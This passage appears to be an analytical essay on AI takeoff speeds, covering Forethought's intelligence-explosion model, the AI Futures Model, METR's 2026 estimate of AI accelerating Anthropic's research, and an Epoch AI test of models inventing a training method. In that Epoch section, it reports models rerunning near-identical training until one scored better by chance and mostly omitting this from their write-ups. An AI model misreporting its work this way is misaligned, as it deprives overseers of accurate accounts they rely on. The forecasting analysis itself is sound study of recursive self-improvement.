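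Another possibility is that human brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, so its owner has to build a slow calculator out of blocks inside the game. If so, beginners would play almost as badly as possible, and a program would enter the human range as soon as it could play at all. AI should cross the human range much faster in tasks the brain evolved for, such as recognising objects and steering around them. Self-driving cars count against this explanation, because they seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers when Alexander wrote.

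A system can also stay within the human range for years because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. A self-driving car may react faster than any human and still fail on icy roads. Overall performance could then rise sharply when developers fix the last serious weakness, which is worrying for anyone who relies on the average.

Finally, the human range may really be wide. Encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee figure is five times the mouse figure, and the human figure is only three times the chimpanzee figure, but the difference in points is larger between chimpanzees and humans (5 against 2). Which step is larger therefore depends on the scale used, as it does with chess ratings. If the human range is wide, steady progress would take a long time to cross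 it in areas such as scientific planning. But evolution produced these large differences quickly, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works.

Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the bottom of the human range to the top, but he hasn't changed his view of how much room there is above it. Chess records bear on both questions. Decades of slow progress count against a quick crossing of the human range, but programs continued to improve far past the best players.

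*Do confident short timelines make sense?* includes a simple argument for expecting the same elsewhere, which is that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Stopping there would be less of a coincidence for systems that learn mainly by copying people, or for tasks where experts are already close to a limit.

### How much better than experts could AI be?

Sotala examines whether people are already close to the limit in predicting complicated events. Errors accumulate as forecasts extend further ahead, so some researchers argue that extra intelligence must soon stop helping. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think people have reached them.

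Some of the evidence comes from superforecasters. In the first year of a large forecasting tournament, their Brier score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants, where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. Their score improved to 0.07 by the end of the second year. They were also more accurate about events 300 days ahead than other participants were about events 100 days ahead. Easier questions may partly explain the improvement between years, but the comparisons with other participants show that skill mattered a great deal.

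Superforecasters achieved this with only a few hours of work a day, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than anyone else. Research on expert decision-making suggests that people can imagine chains of events with only about three causes and six steps. One economist who used three causes (inflation, unemployment and exchange rates) predicted Poland's change to a market economy fairly well, while less skilled experts named only two and relied on ideology. Unemployment rose more slowly than the economist expected because the government was slower to close factories than it had promised. Sotala argues that an AI could run simulations with many more factors, and add a missing one, such as the delay in closing factories, after seeing the result.

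Practice can't produce skill in every field. Chess players and weather forecasters become experts because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein judged long-term political events and the future prices of individual stocks to be practically unpredictable. Sotala replies that predictability depends partly on the predictor's tools. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so a more capable AI might find patterns where human experts see none.

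Sotala concludes that a takeoff within days or weeks is plausible. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that people haven't reached the limit in every field. It gives little indication of how quickly an AI could surpass them. In forecasting, AI teams caught up with professionals in 2026 but were not clearly better by the autumn.

### What extra skill is worth

Even a correct forecast of ability doesn't show how much that ability would change the world. Over many rounds of a contest, a small advantage in each round can make overall victory very likely. According to Thompson and colleagues' chess figures, a program with twice its opponent's compute should score about 60%. If there were no draws, it would win a 101-game match about 98% of the time. A trader who is right on 51% of 10,000 independent, equal bets at even odds makes a profit about 98% of the time, before trading costs.

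Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's essays, argued that the ability to copy a machine would matter more than the slope of any rating curve. Once a machine is excellent at a task, he argued, its owner can copy it almost without limit, and one that was brilliant at picking stocks would drive out human stock-pickers. Felten had answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that unlimited near-perfect chess players would make very little difference to human life. Another reader added in CITP's comments that games, unlike markets, have fixed rules and fully visible positions. Copying also reduces a stock-picking machine's advantage, because once many traders use the same predictions, prices already reflect them.

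The winner's reward can be much larger than the benefit to everyone else. Suppose two laboratories work on the same hundred problems, and one takes nine months for each while the other takes ten. The faster laboratory gets the credit and the patents for all hundred, but the world gets each answer only a month earlier. A modest lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal to competing companies or armies without speeding up science much.

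In other kinds of work, extra skill is worth less as results approach a limit. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well, and success rates of up to 35% without three-dimensional seismic models and 70% with them. If a dry well costs as much as a productive one, the models cut the cost per productive well from about $1.86 billion to $0.93 billion. Perfect predictions would cut it only to $0.65 billion. That further improvement saves less than a third as much as the first, even though it might take far more computing.

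A slow step elsewhere can also limit the benefit. If a new drug takes one year to design and nine years to test, designing it ten times faster saves less than 11 months out of ten years. Felten argues more broadly in the CITP series that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but health had improved much more slowly because people first had to find ways to turn computing into better treatments.

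Better judgement can sometimes shorten the slow step. If one in ten drugs passes its trials and a better designer raises that to one in five, each success needs half as many trials. AI might also do the work of finding uses for computing power, which weakens the comparison with the past.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) disputes the common assumption that superintelligence across all fields would arrive soon after AI research was automated. Automated researchers could write code and propose ideas very quickly and still have to wait for experiments to finish. But Claude Opus 5.5 already needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human attempts on TasteVal's research tasks, so better choices can reduce the waiting. If experiments take up half of a research project's time and nothing shortens them, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. If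 better choices also halve the time spent on experiments, the project can go four times as fast.

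## How takeoff models treat ability above the human range

Takeoff models quantify feedback loops and bottlenecks like these. Most track effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with three times as many operations and a method twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They attribute roughly half of AI progress to software, by which they mean everything except additional compute.

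In takeoff models, once AI does the research, better software gives a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they produce even better software. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the loop can speed up or slow down.

### When the loop speeds up

Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, describe the balance with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research measures total effort, so 200 people working for a year count twice as much as 100 people. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

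If S is the level of software and R is all the research done so far, the definition of r means that

S ∝ R^r, and therefore R ∝ S^(1/r)

Each doubling of software multiplies the total research required by 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. But the AI workforce also gets twice as much done, because its software has doubled. In the simplest case,

time for this doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

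At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, while at r = 0.7 it takes about 35% more. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the tenth takes 35 days at r = 1.2 and almost four years at r = 0.7. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. That is impossible in practice, so the model must also include a limit on how good software can get.

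The simplest case assumes that doubling labour doubles the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden think doubling labour would make research only about 23% faster, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and because experiments need compute as well as labour. They therefore multiply the exponent in the formula by p, which has a median of 0.3. Each doubling then takes 3% less time than the last at r = 1.2, and 9% more at r = 0.7. Progress still speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but much more gradually.

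### Forethought's estimates

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from a measurement by Epoch AI and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| In image recognition, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models (×2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better prompts and other later improvements help too (×1.45) | 4 |
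| Compute for experiments stops growing (×0.75) | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy improvements on ever larger hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 |

Only the first figure and the 9/16 come directly from measured trends. The 9/16 is the ratio of Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for image-recognition efficiency, 9 months, to OpenAI's estimate for a fixed level of performance, 16 months. The other adjustments are largely judgement, and because they are multiplied together, the final figure could easily be on the other side of 1.

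The limit on software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, so human learning would be about 10,000 times as efficient. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

Human learning isn't optimal. An expert spends only a few hours a day on relevant material, much of it badly explained, and the brain may have far too little data for its size. Its signals are also slow, and it can't copy what another brain has learned. Multiplying guesses for such factors gives between 4 and 14 further tenfold improvements. Lowering the upper figure to 10, to avoid counting some gains twice, makes the overall total 6 to 16. For comparison, the training efficiency of GPT-2 improved about a hundredfold in three years, and Epoch AI found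 no example of a much bigger gain.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Holding compute fixed, they estimate that software progress then runs 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They find a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would.

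When their formula is run with the median values, nearly all of the acceleration comes from the initial eightfold speed-up. Software that used to double every three months now doubles in 11 days. The doublings get slightly shorter at first, but r declines steadily toward zero at the limit and drops below 1 after eight of them. The shortest doubling takes only 14% less time than the first, and later ones take longer and longer. As a result, the feedback loop doesn't sustain the initial pace for a full year. The first year brings about 26 doublings, compared with 4 at the old pace and 32 if the initial pace had held.

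The distance to the limit also affects that first year less than it affects how far software eventually improves. With 6 tenfold improvements left instead of 11, there are about 19 doublings that year, and with 16 left there are about 31. The distance matters more in the simulations where r starts well above 1.

### Compute as a bottleneck

A common objection is that more researchers can't speed things up much if they all have to share the same computers. Davidson and Houlden's formula lets labour substitute for compute fairly easily. With the two equally important, and ignoring duplicated effort,

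pace = √(labour × compute)

so 900 times as much labour makes research 30 times as fast. A formula with less substitution gives a very different answer:

pace = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

Here 900 times as much labour doesn't quite double the pace, and no amount of labour can do better than double it.

Faster coding runs into the same limit if half of a project's time goes to other work. A post by Kwa on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers describes one way around it. When code is quick to write, a team can test ideas it would once have had to rule out by thinking.

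The reply to the objection is that researchers would adapt, for example by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and wasting fewer runs on bugs. The AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the compute, and they answered about 40%. The first formula predicts 68% and the second 82%, so the researchers think compute is less of a bottleneck than either formula implies. But they were estimating the effect of losing compute at today's staffing levels, whereas the dispute is about an enormous increase in labour.

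A large slowdown from cutting research labour doesn't imply a large speedup from adding it. Under the second formula, cutting labour 900-fold slows research about 450-fold, but raising it 900-fold only doubles the pace. Another argument overlooks this when it reasons that if a laboratory would progress much more slowly with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the speed, then it should progress much faster with 30 times as many, each thinking 30 times as fast.

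### What extra capability is worth

Davidson and Houlden's estimate accounts for ability above the human range in the second step in the table, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8. A company that doubles its training efficiency can use the gain to train a more capable model. To express that improvement in doublings of software, Davidson and Houlden have to say how many extra copies the added capability is worth.

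Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The model uses 2. If the other adjustments stay in proportion, the machine-learning figure alone would give a final r of almost exactly 1.0 and a central forecast of steady progress, while the human figure alone would give an r of 1.5 and a forecast of acceleration.

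Neither source provides much evidence about ability above the human range, which is where the model applies them. The productivity studies compare people with one another, so they don't cover ability beyond the best human. If an extra step of ability beyond that point raises productivity less than the same step between an average and an excellent researcher, r is too high, and if it raises productivity more, r is too low.

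In their takeoff forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland handled the same problem by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach each level of superhuman AI without AI. They then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. They estimated that AI research would go about 5 times as fast with a system that codes as well as the best people, and 417 times as fast with one that outperforms people at AI research in general. This method doesn't require a value for r, but it does require a guess about how many years people would take to build systems that don't yet exist.

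The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives a median of eight months from the superhuman coder to a "superintelligent AI researcher", and five more to superintelligence in every cognitive field. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that this would fit about ten years of progress at recent rates into 13 months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of even faster progress.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

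The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, is a successor to AI 2027 from the same forecasters. It has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it learns to match the best human researcher's "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers.

In the last stage, taste matters increasingly. Once coding is instant, making it faster doesn't help, and the company has only so much compute for experiments. Progress then depends on how much the company learns from each experiment. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve what its makers call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each improvement arrive sooner than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

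The model measures taste in standard deviations and assumes that experiments become more valuable as taste rises, up to a limit. It bases this relationship on a survey of 12 people. Such a survey can give a reasonable idea of how much more a very good researcher gets out of an experiment than a typical researcher does, because the respondents have worked with both. It is weaker evidence about a researcher nine standard deviations above the average, because nobody has worked with one.

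A small error in the survey grows quickly outside the human range. If each standard deviation made experiments 1.5 times as valuable, three would make them 3.4 times as valuable and nine would make them 38 times as valuable. If the true figure were 1.8, the results would be 5.8 and 198. The 20% error per step grows to a factor of 1.7 at three standard deviations, the edge of the human range, and to a factor of about five at nine. The upper limit therefore matters a great deal, because it sets where the multiplication stops.

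In some runs of the model, AI goes from the best human level at AI research to superintelligence in months, while in others the feedback loop stalls until the company gets more compute. With one developer's settings, the chance of superintelligence is 26% within a year of fully automated coding and 43% within three years. That developer's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware production.

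### Counting by rank or by standard deviation

These forecasts need a way to convert effective compute into ability beyond the best human. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered two, one based on rank among people and one on standard deviations.

Davidson and Houlden use the mapping by rank. Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would also be more capable, by the equivalent of a 100-million-fold improvement in rank within a profession. By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute improves rank about 22-fold, so a one-in-a-thousand performer becomes one in 22,000. Above the best human, the ranking continues with imaginary people, so one in a trillion means the best performer you would expect among a trillion people.

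If ability follows a bell curve, a mapping by standard deviations soon diverges from a mapping by rarity. In this table, the two agree on the first step, from one in a thousand to one in a million. The standard-deviation mapping then adds the same number of standard deviations at each later step.

| Effective compute | Rank | Standard deviations above average, by rank | By equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
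| 1 | 1 in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 180 | 1 in a million | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 32,000 | 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 5.6 million | 1 in a trillion | 7.0 | 8.1 |

The tail of the bell curve thins so quickly that each thousandfold improvement in rank adds fewer standard deviations of ability than the one before. If each additional standard deviation made experiments 1.5 times as valuable, the same growth in compute would make them about 5 times as valuable under the first mapping and 7.6 times under the second.

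The difference between measuring ability by rank and measuring it in standard deviations becomes much larger in definitions of superintelligence. Both AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model define a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human researcher at the company is twice that person's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, measuring by rank adds two more factors of a thousand, so the AI must be one in a billion, or 6.0 standard deviations above average. The requirement is higher when the lead is measured in standard deviations. The AI must then be 6.2 above the best researcher and 9.3 above average, which would be about one in 10²⁰, when only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

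At Greenblatt's rate, the first target takes between four and five tenfold increases in effective compute beyond the best human. The second takes about thirteen, which is more than Davidson and Houlden's median distance to the limits of software. Two forecasters who agree on every trend could still disagree about whether "superintelligence" in this sense is two years away or impossible with current hardware. These figures also assume that the bell curve holds far past the point where anyone could check it.

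### The same growth with three different results

The spacing of an ability scale is arbitrary, but the amount of research a more able system gets done is not. For example, whether an experiment brings as much progress as two ordinary ones is a matter of fact.

Suppose an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. To isolate the effect of taste, keep the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments fixed. The first tenfold increase in effective compute makes each experiment 1.5 times as valuable, and each tenfold increase takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The value of further increases depends on the mapping:

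- Capped: each tenfold increase closes half the remaining distance to a maximum of 2.
- Logarithmic: each one adds 0.5.
- Exponential: each one multiplies the value by 1.5.

For each tenfold increase, the table shows the value of an experiment at the start and how long the increase takes relative to the first.

| Tenfold increase | Capped: value | Time | Logarithmic: value | Time | Exponential: value | Time |
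|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 2.25 | 0.87 |
| Fourth | 1.88 | 1.46 | 2.5 | 1.10 | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| Fifth | 1.94 | 1.98 | 3.0 | 1.28 | 5.1 | 0.76 |
| Sixth | 1.97 | 2.73 | 3.5 | 1.54 | 7.6 | 0.71 |

All three mappings begin with the same acceleration, so someone who saw only the first two increases couldn't tell them apart and could fit an exponential curve to the data exactly. The sixth increase takes nearly four times as long under the capped mapping as under the exponential one. If the first increase took six months, all six would take about two and a half years under the exponential mapping and more than four and a half under the capped one.

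The logarithmic case is probably the easiest to misread, because progress slows down even though value has no ceiling. Each gain in ability adds the same amount to the value of an experiment, while the work gets harder by a constant factor. For progress to keep accelerating, each gain in ability must multiply research output by more than the work grows. With a multiplier of 1.3 instead of 1.5, even the exponential case would slow down, since each step would take 1.4 times as much research as the one before.

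### Which parameters depend on benchmarks

Benchmark ceilings have little effect on the starting value of r. Researchers estimated it from the compute needed to reach a given score in different years. As long as that score is well below the maximum, it represents the same ability each year, and errors in the answer key largely cancel out. A weakness of this method is that it measures how quickly people reduced the compute needed for an existing level of performance, which may be easier than reaching a new level.

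Several other parameters don't use benchmarks, so benchmark ceilings don't affect them, though they can be badly wrong for other reasons. The distance to the limits comes from estimates of the brain's computing, the initial speed-up comes mostly from surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, and p comes from assumptions about how well people work in parallel.

Benchmark ceilings are more likely to distort forecasts of when takeoff begins. The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. If a shortage of long tasks makes the horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do, the model's forecast for automation will be too late. Other tests of research skills also reach their ceilings. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results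 of published papers, rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

When research taste is scored against experts' answer keys, scores can level off near the experts' own. A forecaster who fitted a curve to those scores would find something like the capped mapping, whether or not ability really levels off there. Measuring how much compute a system saves, as TasteVal does, avoids this problem.

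### How much has AI sped up AI research?

In late 2026 METR published the first outside measurement of the loop's early stages. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

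Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained ability at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR thinks AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

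Saturated tests probably make the acceleration look smaller than it is, since they understate the newest models' ability, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But if the index exaggerates differences at the top of its scale, some of the speed-up comes from the scale itself. The trend in the newest data also depends on models the public hasn't seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that without those models, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed.

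Few forecasters expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Fully automated coding arrives three to five years later in the AI Futures Model than in its makers' previous model, largely because they assumed AI would help less before that point. A doubled pace is evidence against that revision.

### From faster progress to more productive researchers

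Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast to double the total growth rate. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because experiments also need compute.

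The table applies this to two of METR's estimates, assuming that software normally supplies half of progress and that AI accounts for all of the speed-up. The last two columns use the two formulas for labour and compute above.

| Overall pace | Software pace | Labour needed, easy substitution | Labour needed, strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 9× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | Impossible |

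Cotra estimates a speedup of about tenfold, after allowing for the fact that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra describes this as every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the size of this effect a particularly tractable crux, because a higher figure would substantially shorten its author's timelines and a lower one might lengthen those of people at Anthropic.

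The main estimate also counts against a strong compute bottleneck, since no amount of labour could have produced it under the second formula. This evidence isn't decisive, because 1.4 fits either formula and self-reports are weak support. People may count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR's figures can't show whether it compounds, because they give only one average rate before October 2025 and another after it, and a single jump in pace would look the same as the start of a continuous acceleration. In Forethought's terms, the figures are evidence about the initial speed-up but little evidence about r. Estimating r would require checking whether the pace keeps rising over several more doublings, after subtracting the effect of growing compute.

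Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders cannot check how thorough it was.

### Can AI do the research alone?

An experiment by Epoch AI gives a less dramatic picture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

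GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 found nothing that worked. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they mostly left this out of their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

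This is a single task, and people had already picked it out as a success. A typical human researcher given the same chips and a free choice of ideas might also have failed to match SDPO. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The two findings are compatible. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". AI can make a researcher ten times as productive by doing nine-tenths of the work almost instantly, but the remaining tenth then limits how fast the research goes. If that tenth is choosing what to try and recognising what worked, further gains depend on research taste, as in the AI Futures Model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*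 tracks how much of that remainder people still do. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

### Algorithms and compute

Forethought's assumption that software supplies half of progress may be too low. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that developers outside Anthropic typically overestimate how much compute its models use. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the strongest models could still have used more.

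Forethought's explosion is bigger if software supplies a larger share of AI progress. The 26 doublings in the median first year count as about three years of progress if software normally supplies half of it, and almost five if it supplies three-quarters. But a larger share also makes METR's result easier to explain. At three-quarters, software would have to improve only 2.2 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, and researchers would need to be about five times as productive instead of eight. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the required software speed-up would fall just below 2, which is possible even under the strong-bottleneck formula.

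A lower training budget would also shrink the estimated distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the gap between AI and human learning efficiency assumes a system trained with 10²⁸ operations. If 10²⁶ turned out to be enough to automate AI research, the feedback loop would start sooner, but the gap would be a factor of about a hundred instead of ten thousand, leaving two fewer tenfold improvements before software learns as efficiently as people do.

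Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with better algorithms producing most of the gains, if researchers find those algorithms by running experiments. A company with more chips would then make faster progress even if it never trained a larger model. Forethought's simulation holds compute fixed after automation, but in reality companies would keep adding chips.
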